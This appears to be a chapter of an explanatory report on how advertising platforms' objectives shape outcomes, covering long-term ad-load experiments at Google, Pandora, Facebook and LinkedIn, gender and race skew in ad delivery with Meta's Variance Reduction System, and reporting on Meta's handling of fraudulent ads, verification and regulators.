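Meta's incremental attribution option lets advertisers change the objective to conversions that their ads caused. Loomer (2025), in *Incremental Attribution Explained*, dates its rollout to the spring of 2025. Machine-learning models predict which conversions the ads caused, and the system looks for people likely to produce more of them. The option therefore affects who sees the ads as well as what the advertiser's report contains.

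The option is not prominent. In *New Incremental Attribution Details*, Loomer found it under "See more options" for campaigns that maximise the number of conversions on a website. Some marketing managers may also be reluctant to use it, since a campaign aimed at people like X would report five purchases instead of 105.

Advertisers who tested the setting saw an average improvement of 20%, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance*. But Meta sells these ads and estimates their effect with a model that outsiders cannot inspect. A lift test would give an advertiser a more direct check.

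### How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

An ad can also affect how people respond to later ads. Someone who clicks on several useless ads may stop clicking on ads, a habit known as ads blindness. A short A/B test ends too early to record the lost revenue.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the effect of ads on people's habits on its search page. Running an ordinary test for longer was not enough. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, any difference in their clicks reflects both the extra ads on the page that day and the habits people have formed, and the effect of habits is often much smaller.

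Google's first solution was to show both groups the same ads after the test ended. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had experienced before. But this gave no results until the test was over, which could take months.

To track the change as it happened, each day the team also drew a new random sample of cookies, the small files that identify a browser, from a large pool of users who normally saw the standard ads. It showed this sample the extra ads for that day only. The long-term group and the daily sample saw the same version of the page that day, but only the long-term group was used to it. The difference in their click rates showed how much users' behaviour had changed.

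Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and it depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. An exponential curve described this movement fairly well. If searches and prices per click stay the same, long-term revenue follows from two measurements:

1 + long-term change in revenue = (1 + immediate change in revenue) × (1 + learned change in clicking)

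After t days, a fraction 1 − e^(−kt) of the eventual change in users' behaviour has happened, where k is how fast they learn. Suppose extra ads immediately raise revenue by 6% but eventually make people 8% less likely to click, and half of that decline happens in the first 60 days. After two weeks, revenue is still up by 4.7%. The gain disappears after about three and a half months, and in the long run revenue is 2.5% lower than before the extra ads.

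Each long-term study took about three months, so Google could not run one for every proposed change. Hohnhold and colleagues instead used the results to build models that predict the learned change from the quality of the ads. These predictions became part of a launch metric, which let Google account for long-term effects in ordinary short tests.

As a result, Google altered its ad auction's ranking score in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click on an ad, and Ad Rank still takes account of the page an ad leads to. Google also cut the ad load on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but they do not give the revenue figures. Their method also focuses mainly on how often people click, so if someone stopped using the site altogether, that would not show up as a lower click rate.

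### Pandora's listeners

In an experiment from June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora, an internet radio service, measured how much almost 35 million listeners used the service (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Each of nine groups had three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

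Each additional ad per hour reduced listening on Pandora in the final month by 2.1%. The total number of ads mattered more than how Pandora arranged them, although listeners slightly preferred frequent short breaks to fewer long ones. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or giving up on Pandora, and about 18% came from people listening less on the days they used it.

At first, a 1% increase in ad load cut listening by about 0.02%, but by the end of the experiment it cut listening by 0.07%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a test lasting a month or two could have missed two-thirds of the loss.

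Even so, the long-term loss was small compared with the increase in ads. The group with the highest ad load heard 38% more ads an hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less in the final month, so it still heard roughly 34% more ads in total. If advertisers had paid the same price for the extra ads, Pandora would have earned more ad revenue. The longer test made the estimated loss of listening much larger, but unlike in the Google-style example above, the loss did not outweigh the gain from extra ads.

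Heavier ad loads also led more people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month. The researchers needed random assignment to find this, because ordinary statistical comparisons wrongly suggested that more ads reduced subscriptions.

In a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening again took over a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. According to Goli and colleagues, Pandora could earn more from subscriptions, without losing advertising profit, by redistributing ads among its users. Listeners might be worse off, however, because an objective that includes subscription income can make it profitable to annoy people who are likely to pay to avoid the ads.

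### Nine years without ads on Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, asked how much ads reduce Facebook's value to its users. They used a group that Facebook had already set aside to measure the combined effect of its many experiments. People in this group had seen almost no ads in their feeds for up to nine years. The researchers ran an experiment that gave users a reason to say truthfully how much money they would want in return for giving up Facebook.

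Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied how much 53,083 Facebook users would have to be paid to give up the service, and found no significant difference between people who saw ads and people who did not. In the 2024 version of the study, the median user wanted about $32 a month, and the study could have detected a difference of $3.18. Ads may therefore bother users only slightly, or the useful products people discover through ads may offset the annoyance.

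Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, which has a stake in the result. The survey also covered only current Facebook users, so it missed anyone ads had driven off the platform. Pandora's experiment suggests that this omission could matter, because about 40% of the lost listening came from people who were no longer active in the final month.

The Google, Pandora and Facebook results are more compatible than they appear. If Pandora's straight-line relationship held down to zero ads, removing all ads would increase listening by about 8%. The Facebook study could rule out only differences larger than about 10% of what users thought the service was worth. Listening hours and dollar valuations are different measures, but the Facebook study could easily have missed an effect of Pandora's size.

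The ads also differ. An audio ad stops the music, while a Facebook user can scroll past an ad and a Google user can easily ignore one. Google loses a paid click when that happens, so its revenue can fall even if people value its search engine as much as before. Facebook users may also have nowhere else to find the same friends, whereas Pandora's listeners could switch to another source of music.

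### Putting a price on annoyance

A platform that knows how users respond to ads can maximise revenue while keeping engagement above a set minimum. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes revenue and engagement on the professional network LinkedIn as two "often conflicting objectives". LinkedIn published a method for balancing them in *Ads Allocation in Feed via Constrained Optimization*.

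In a simple version of the problem, each space in the feed can hold an ad or a post. Let r be the revenue the platform expects from the ad, a the engagement it expects if it shows the ad, and u the engagement it expects from the best available post. The platform wants to maximise total revenue while keeping total engagement above the floor. The standard solution introduces a multiplier, written λ, and shows the ad only if

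r > λ × (u − a)

The multiplier λ puts a price on user annoyance that reduces engagement. Suppose λ is 20 cents per interaction, such as a like or a comment. If the post would bring 0.10 interactions on average and the ad 0.02, showing the ad loses 0.08 interactions, worth 1.6 cents, so the system shows the ad only if it earns more than that.

Engineers choose the engagement floor and then search for the λ that keeps engagement just above it. A higher floor might push λ up to 30 cents, and the 2-cent ad would no longer appear because it would need to earn 2.4 cents. If engagement is well above the floor, λ is zero and any ad that brings in money can appear. Managers can also read λ as the revenue the platform would gain by lowering the floor by one interaction.

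The rule can also be written as r + λa > λu, which makes λu a kind of bid on behalf of the post. *Blending Advertising with Organic Content in E-commerce via Virtual Bids*, by Carrion, Wang and colleagues, uses virtual bids to combine ads with unpaid listings at the Chinese online shop JD.com.

*Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) presents a method that maximises clicks while keeping revenue above a minimum. The reverse is to maximise revenue while keeping engagement above a minimum. The two approaches can produce the same feed on an ordinary day, but they behave differently when ad prices fall. A platform with a revenue minimum has to show more ads to meet it, while one with an engagement minimum accepts lower revenue.

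A system can meet a minimum for total engagement and still give some people a very poor feed, as long as others make up the total. *Large scale multi-objective optimization* (2016), which also discusses LinkedIn, therefore considers limits for individual users, such as no more than three ads a day. *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds* (2022) combines a minimum gap between ads with a cap on the average share of ads across a shopping app.

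The engagement estimates also have to cover a long enough period. Yan and colleagues ran experiments at LinkedIn to see how members' behaviour changed over time under different ad loads. If the eventual loss is three times the immediate one, as it was at Pandora, the ad in the example loses 0.24 interactions rather than 0.08. At 20 cents per interaction, it would have to earn 4.8 cents to be worth showing.

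## Why do ads reach some groups and not others?

An employer can open a job ad to every adult in a city and still reach mostly men. This difference between the people an advertiser allows to see an ad and the people who see it is called delivery skew, and it can arise without anyone intending it. An auction that ranks ads by expected revenue sends each ad to people who seem likely to respond and are cheap to reach, and both the predicted response and the price can vary with sex, race or age.

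### How a job ad ends up with a male audience

Suppose the employer bids 75 cents a click, and the platform's model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The ad is then worth $15 per thousand impressions among men and $7.50 among women. If rival ads set the price at $10 for everyone, the employer wins the auctions for men and loses those for women. Predictions of 1.4% and 1.3% would have the same effect, because the ad would be worth $10.50 among men and $9.75 among women. Real predictions vary from person to person, and real prices vary from one auction to the next, so the audience usually skews male rather than being entirely male.

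The predictions may well be accurate. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, note that even a perfectly accurate model will skew delivery if groups respond at different rates, and that evening out the audience will then lose some clicks. But a model may also rely on a stereotype, such as the idea that only men are interested in engineering. Removing sex from the model's inputs would not solve either problem, because people's habits and interests carry much of the same information. Meta (2023) acknowledges that interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers cannot target people by gender, age or zip code.

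Prices can skew delivery even if the model predicts the same response from everyone. Suppose a job ad is worth $10 per thousand impressions, whoever sees it. Other advertisers' bids have set the price at $12 for women and $8 for men, perhaps because shops earn more from female customers. The ad loses every auction for women and wins every auction for men, so only men see it. A better prediction model would not change this, because the skew comes from what other advertisers will pay. Bidding $13 could win the auctions for women too, but it might not help, because software designed to get the most impressions from a limited budget would keep buying the cheaper ones shown to men.

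### Separating the causes from outside

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic bias?*, studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw it. According to Corpus and Koenecke, this happened because competition among advertisers made women more expensive to reach. A model that predicted more clicks from men would produce the same pattern, so this explanation depends on separate evidence about prices, and it may not hold for other ads.

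Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, compared Facebook ads that had the same budget and targeting but different images. Ads about bodybuilding went to an audience more than 80% male. The ads all faced the same competition for women's attention, so prices alone can't explain why their audiences differed, and the platform must have responded to the content. The comparison can't show whether the platform's predictions were accurate, and men may be more interested in bodybuilding.

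A platform whose job ad reaches mostly men could argue that more men have the right qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, separated the skew that qualifications could explain from the skew that they could not by running ads for different jobs at the same time, to the same audience. If two firms both want drivers with an ordinary licence, but one firm's ad reaches mostly men and the other's mostly women, qualifications can't explain the difference. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, say the earlier audit showed that skewed delivery may break employment discrimination law. Comparing ads this way does not show whether the software learned the skew from past clicks, the wording of the ad or something else.

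The campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral images and wording. It found that Facebook showed the ads selectively by sex, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer for a Dutch women's rights group, in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Because the images were neutral, they can't explain the difference, but the type of job or the price of reaching women still could.

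A newer audit looked at Google Search. Corpus and Koenecke tested the effect of changing an advertiser's objective, working with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally because women were underrepresented among the state's business owners. From April to November 2024 it ran two campaigns with identical settings, except that it told Google to maximise clicks in one and conversions in the other. A conversion meant a further click on a useful link within the agency's website.

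Among users whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign. Men were more likely to click on the ad, and women were slightly more likely to convert, so each campaign may have favoured the group more likely to take the action it was optimised for. Corpus and Koenecke could not confirm this because they could not see inside Google's auction. More men than women may also search for business terms, which would give men more chances to see the ad. But both campaigns used the same keywords, so that alone would not explain why men's share of impressions differed by more than six percentage points.

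In early 2025 the agency tried separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets. In the version that maximised clicks, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, which implies that an impression cost about 10% more for women than for men. This is direct evidence of a price difference, but only for one agency's keywords over six weeks, and it doesn't show how much of the original skew came from prices.

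### The settlement's limit on skew

In June 2022 the United States sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing and housing ads. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the suit as the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under that law. The suit challenged the options that let advertisers include or exclude protected groups, a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and the delivery algorithm. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and that its algorithms affected groups differently.

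The two sides settled within a week. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. It also stopped using the lookalike tool for housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

The system adds a constraint to the auction's usual objective: the people who see a housing ad should resemble the people who were eligible to see it. It measures the gap between the two audiences, which the settlement calls the variance, as follows:

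gap = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|

If men make up half of the eligible audience and 60% of the actual audience, the gap is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to the other for the two audiences to match. The job ad that reached only men would have a gap of 50%.

Meta calculates the gap separately for sex and for race. It uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surnames and zip codes, with four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and other. Meta calculates each group's share of the eligible audience from the number of ad impressions, rather than people, across all advertisers over the previous 30 days. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women see twice as many ads, women count as two-thirds of the eligible audience.

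Once enough people have seen the ad, the system measures the gap and begins adjusting the bids. It keeps measuring throughout the campaign, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). For each possible viewer, a machine-learning module receives the latest measurement and a numerical summary of that person, which does not state their sex or race. The module then raises or lowers the bid. In the job-ad example, multiplying the $10 bid by 1.3 would raise it to $13 and win impressions shown to women. Multiplying it by 0.7 would lower it to $7 and lose impressions shown to men.

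Leaving sex and race labels out of the bidding decision may make little practical difference, because the aim is still to change the audience's make-up by sex and race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system achieves this aim, the result is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly.

### The targets and the reviews

The settlement requires a certain share of housing ads, but not all of them, to stay within the limit. This share rose in three stages during 2023. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court (2023), and the results for two later periods. The targets for the end of 2023 still applied in 2024.

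| Gap allowed | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

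The results come from Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, which Meta proposed and pays and the Justice Department accepted. Its calculations matched Meta's exactly in both periods, but this is only limited reassurance because Guidehouse used aggregated data that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data but did not run its own ads.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in March, reports a fault in how Meta sampled eligible users. In the last five weeks of 2023, about a quarter of the samples contained fewer people than Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated that any effect on the results was smaller than the margin by which Meta beat its targets. In its October review, Guidehouse found that the sampling met the expected standard again.

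### An independent test of the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ad with and without it. They couldn't switch it off for real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, so they used six ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and university courses. They labelled one copy of each as a housing ad to switch the system on. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from North Carolina voter records and balanced by race and sex. Running the test three times for each ad and each characteristic gave 36 comparisons.

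In all 18 comparisons that measured race, the racial gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, the system brought the gap below 5%. The other 18 comparisons measured sex, and there was less to correct because the gap was already below 5% in 15 of them without the system.

Meta doesn't publish the eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. This method assumes that the system works, which biases the results in its favour. But the change in who saw the hair-product ad is hard to dismiss. Black users received about 60–65% of its impressions normally, and about 43–44% when it carried the housing label.

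When the researchers labelled the same ad as a job or credit ad, the system had much less effect, and Black users received 55–60% of the impressions. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023, but the settlement's targets covered only housing. The comparison used only one ad in three repetitions, so it doesn't give a reliable average for job or credit ads. It does suggest that the system can have less effect on ads without a binding target.

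### Who pays for a more even audience

Across the 36 comparisons, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. The job ad from earlier shows why costs can rise. Suppose the employer has $80 to spend, women make up half the eligible audience, and prices stay at $12 for women and $8 for men.

| How the $80 is spent | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Gap | Cost per thousand |
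|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 10,000 | 0 | 50% | $8.00 |
| Equal budgets | 5,000 | 3,333 | 10% | $9.60 |
| Equal impressions | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0% | $10.00 |

The platform collects the same $80 in every row. The employer is worse off because its money buys fewer impressions, and so are the men who no longer see the ad.

Women gain in this example, but a system can also close the gap without showing the ad to more women. If an ad reaches 6,000 men and 4,000 women, the system can cut the number of men to 4,000. Researchers call this levelling down. In four of the six comparisons that used the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it with the system on. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could require total impressions not to fall, or bear part of the cost by changing how it prices these ads.

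They also tested a simpler alternative that divided the $20 equally among White men, White women, Black men and Black women. In most comparisons, the equal split reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. It doesn't guarantee equal impressions, as the table shows, and it may still cost more than an ordinary campaign. Corpus and Koenecke found that separate Google campaigns for men and women cost more per impression than one open to everyone.

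The agency could reduce the extra cost by including people whose sex Google had not inferred. Google doesn't let advertisers target this group alone, so the agency paired it with men in some campaigns and with women in others. Including the group also avoided excluding people Google knows little about, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. But the compromise hardly changed the audience of the click campaign, in which men still received 54.7% of the impressions given to users of known sex.

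Meta bars housing, job and credit advertisers in the United States from targeting by gender, so they can't split their budgets this way themselves. Meta would have to do it for them, using the information it already uses to measure the gap.

### What the targets leave out

The targets count impressions, so an ad that one hundred men see once and one woman sees a hundred times has no gap by sex. They also give a small ad the same weight as a large one. Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads to estimate how much this equal weighting could matter. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, which the 81% target for race would permit, nearly 79% of impressions would fall outside the limit, compared with only 19% of impressions if the exempt ads were chosen at random. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta exploited this.

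*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide based on the same research, explains that checking one characteristic at a time can also miss disparities between groups defined by a combination of characteristics. Suppose the eligible audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. An ad shown only to Black women and White men, in equal numbers, would have no gap by sex or by race, though half of the eligible people would never see it.

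The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The public record does not show whether it ended then or whether Meta has kept the system running. The Justice Department last updated its page on the case in January 2025, and the most recent review listed there is from October 2024. The Fair Housing Act applies with or without the settlement, but the numerical targets and regular reviews came from the settlement.

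## What does a revenue objective do with fraudulent ads?

An honest ad and a fraudulent ad with the same bid and predicted action rate have the same expected revenue. The fraudulent ad may well have more, because one victim of a fake investment scheme can lose thousands of dollars, so its promoters can afford high bids, and promises of easy money attract clicks. To keep such ads out, a platform needs a separate rule or another term in the ranking score, such as Meta's term for ad quality.

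Most of what outsiders know about Meta's rules comes from internal documents that Reuters began reporting on in November 2025. According to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Ads with clear signs of fraud earned about $7 billion a year, and staff estimated that users saw 15 billion of them a day. Meta replied that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads. Meta said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

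### How sure to be before blocking

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Reuters found that Meta bans the advertiser only if this probability is at least 95%. A high threshold protects honest businesses from bans but lets more fraud through, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose a legitimate ad is worth v, a fraudulent one does net harm h, and the probability of fraud is p. Showing the ad then has an expected value of (1 − p)v − ph. Blocking is right when this is negative, which happens when

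p > v ÷ (v + h)

A 95% threshold therefore implies that h is one nineteenth of v. Of 100 ads that each have a 95% chance of being fraudulent, about 95 are frauds and 5 are honest. Showing them all breaks even only if the frauds together do no more harm than the honest ads do good.

| Harm from a fraudulent ad, relative to the value of a legitimate one | Block when the probability of fraud exceeds |
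|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 95% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Most people who see a scam ad scroll past it, so h is an average over many people who lose nothing and a few who lose a lot. But a scammer who stays in business must take at least as much from victims as the ads cost. If honest and fraudulent ads sell for similar prices, it is hard to see how the average fraud could do so little harm, unless we count the platform's income from the scam as a benefit.

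If only Meta's own money counts, h is what a fraudulent ad eventually costs the company in fines and lost business, minus what the scammer pays for it, and it could be negative. In November 2024, Meta's staff put revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, which they thought almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. In another document, the expected penalties were up to $1 billion. If h is negative, the formula gives a threshold above 100%, so blocking an ad is never profitable.

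Some fraud, however, threatens revenue. In 2022 Meta told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because these scams could upset advertisers and reduce engagement.

The formula is only an illustration, and the reporting does not cover how Meta chose 95%. A ban also stops an honest shop from running any future ads on the platform, which raises v. A badly calibrated model might give a score of 95% to a group of advertisers when only 80% of them are fraudulent.

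If the value of an honest advertiser and the harm done by a fraudulent one grow in the same proportion with size, the threshold for blocking an advertiser should be the same for large and small ones. Yet Reuters reports that a small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

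The calculation also changes because Meta charges suspected scammers more when they fall below the 95% threshold. Suppose the surcharge stops 90% of fraudulent impressions and only 10% of legitimate ones. Allowing the remaining ads is then worth 0.9(1 − p)v − 0.1ph, and a 95% threshold is right if h is about 47% of v. A surcharge that deterred scammers this much more than honest advertisers would make a high threshold much easier to defend.

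### When a surcharge raises revenue

In 2024, Meta introduced these surcharges, which it calls "penalty bids". The reporting does not include the formula, but the second-price rule described earlier shows how such a penalty could work.

Suppose a suspect ad is worth $0.20 per impression to the platform and its only rival is worth $0.15. Without a penalty, the suspect ad wins and its advertiser pays $0.15. If the platform cuts the suspect ad's score by 20%, to $0.16, the ad still wins, but its advertiser pays $0.15 ÷ 0.8, or $0.1875, to match the rival. If the platform cuts the score by 30%, to $0.14, the rival wins.

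| Cut in the suspect's score | Score after the cut | Winner | Platform collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 | Suspect | $0.15 |
| 20% | $0.16 | Suspect | $0.1875 |
| 30% | $0.14 | Rival | $0.14 |
| 50% | $0.10 | Rival | $0.10 |

As with the deduction for an annoying ad, a small cut raises revenue and a large one removes the ad. Over many auctions, the same cut can do both. If the rival's score is equally likely to be anything from zero to $0.20, then with a 20% cut the suspect loses a fifth of its auctions, but the platform's average revenue rises from 10 cents to 11.2 cents. With a 50% cut, the suspect loses half of its auctions and average revenue is back at 10 cents. Revenue falls below that only if the cut is larger than 50%, as long as the bids stay the same.

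Bids would probably change, since scammers might bid less or leave. Reuters describes the financial effect on Meta as mixed, because it sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each. Meta said the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that its tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. It did not say how large either decline was. If those results are accurate, Meta was not just collecting more money from the same ads.

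A platform can also impose a surcharge instead of a ban. Reuters' *Meta tolerates rampant ad fraud from China to safeguard billions in revenue* describes Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of Tengze's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging Tengze more. By the formula above, blocking every ad from such an advertiser is right if a deceptive ad does at least as much harm as an honest one does good. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Tengze but did not say when.

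### What the software does and what managers decided

According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system is designed to match ads to users' interests. Nobody at Meta has to decide to show these users more scams for this to happen. Suppose a scammer bids $1 a click, and a user's earlier click on a similar ad raises the predicted click rate from 1% to 3%. The expected revenue from showing that user the ad rises from $10 to $30 per thousand impressions. People who are easy to deceive become a more valuable audience for the next scammer, even though the model does not distinguish scams from other ads. In its general reply, Meta said that it fights fraud because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want it.

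Managers decided how much revenue Meta would give up to reduce fraud. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that could cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. The limit included revenue lost when the team blocked legitimate ads by mistake. If Meta lost a dollar for every dollar of ads blocked, $135 million would cover less than 4% of the $3.5 billion from the legally riskier scam ads. Meta would actually lose less than a dollar for each dollar blocked, because the next bidder would fill the space. Meta said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

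Managers also set targets to cut the share of revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

Meta's business in China suggests how much enforcement matters. Chinese companies spent over $18 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people abroad. According to Reuters, Meta calculated that 19% of this money came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team after input from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%.

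Nothing in the account suggests the ranking objective changed in this period, so enforcement probably explains most of the fall and the rise. Meta said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, including in China.

In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts covered by special protections for Meta's partner agencies. When somebody asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Meta said these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

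These documents are good evidence of what some employees estimated, proposed and told one another, but weaker evidence of company policy. Meta calls them a selective view, and it disputes a strategy document's account of a decision to act only in response to impending regulation. The reporting also does not include the weights in the ranking score or the number of advertisers just below the 95% threshold, so outsiders cannot calculate how much fraud a lower threshold would stop.

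The documents also can't show that a revenue objective makes this much fraud inevitable. In April 2025 an internal review of online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Google also sells ads by auction, so if the review was right, the difference must come from something else, such as how each company checks its advertisers.

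### Verifying advertisers

An advertiser on Meta usually needs only an account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. A banned scammer can open another. Verification, which means checking an advertiser's identity before accepting its ads, makes it harder for a banned scammer to return.

Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025). A 4.8% loss would be about $7.9 billion of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Staff also thought Meta could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. Meta replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools.

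Taiwan required platforms by law to verify all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. In the blocking formula, the threatened fines raised h for Meta.

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scams fell by 96% and impersonation scams by 94% over a year. But these figures cover only particular kinds of scam, and the ministry had also introduced its own ad-scanning software and a website for reporting ads.

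Some of the fraud moved to other countries. Many scammers target several countries at once, so when Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its software showed them more often in the others. Staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move with it. A test in one country therefore overstates how much verification reduces fraud worldwide. It also understates how much revenue Meta would lose if every country required verification, because Meta could not show the blocked ads elsewhere.

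Meta tried to avoid such a requirement in Japan. Regulators there judged the company partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads, for obvious scams. Staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta says this was not misleading, because it also removed the ads from its platforms and fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. However, cleaning up the searches that regulators use makes those searches a poor guide to the remaining ads, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

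Meta has since extended advertiser verification. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its ad revenue in 2024, and Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) sets a goal of 90% by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. Meta says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, the company said it preferred a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". The goal is a share of revenue rather than of advertisers, so many small accounts could remain unverified.

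### Regulators and courts in 2026

Meta also says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures don't measure how many scam ads it missed, and an ad that nobody reported may still have reached many people. They also can't be compared with the estimate of 15 billion a day, which counts every showing of an ad. An estimate of how often users see scams would be more useful. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta gives such estimates for violent content and nudity, and promises more comprehensive data on scams in future reports.

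Court cases in the United States have had mixed results. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudsters' Facebook ads in June. In August a California judge dismissed another suit, over fake investment ads, but gave the plaintiffs one more chance to amend it (Price, 2026, *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Again*). In an earlier case, described in TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, a judge initially refused Meta the legal protection that platforms usually have for other people's content because, if the allegations were true, Meta had played too large a part in creating the ads. The judge later dismissed the claims on other grounds.

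The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April, relying heavily on the Reuters documents (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*). Rhode Island's attorney general followed in October. The documents' figures are no more reliable for being repeated in a complaint, but a trial could bring out the evidence behind them.

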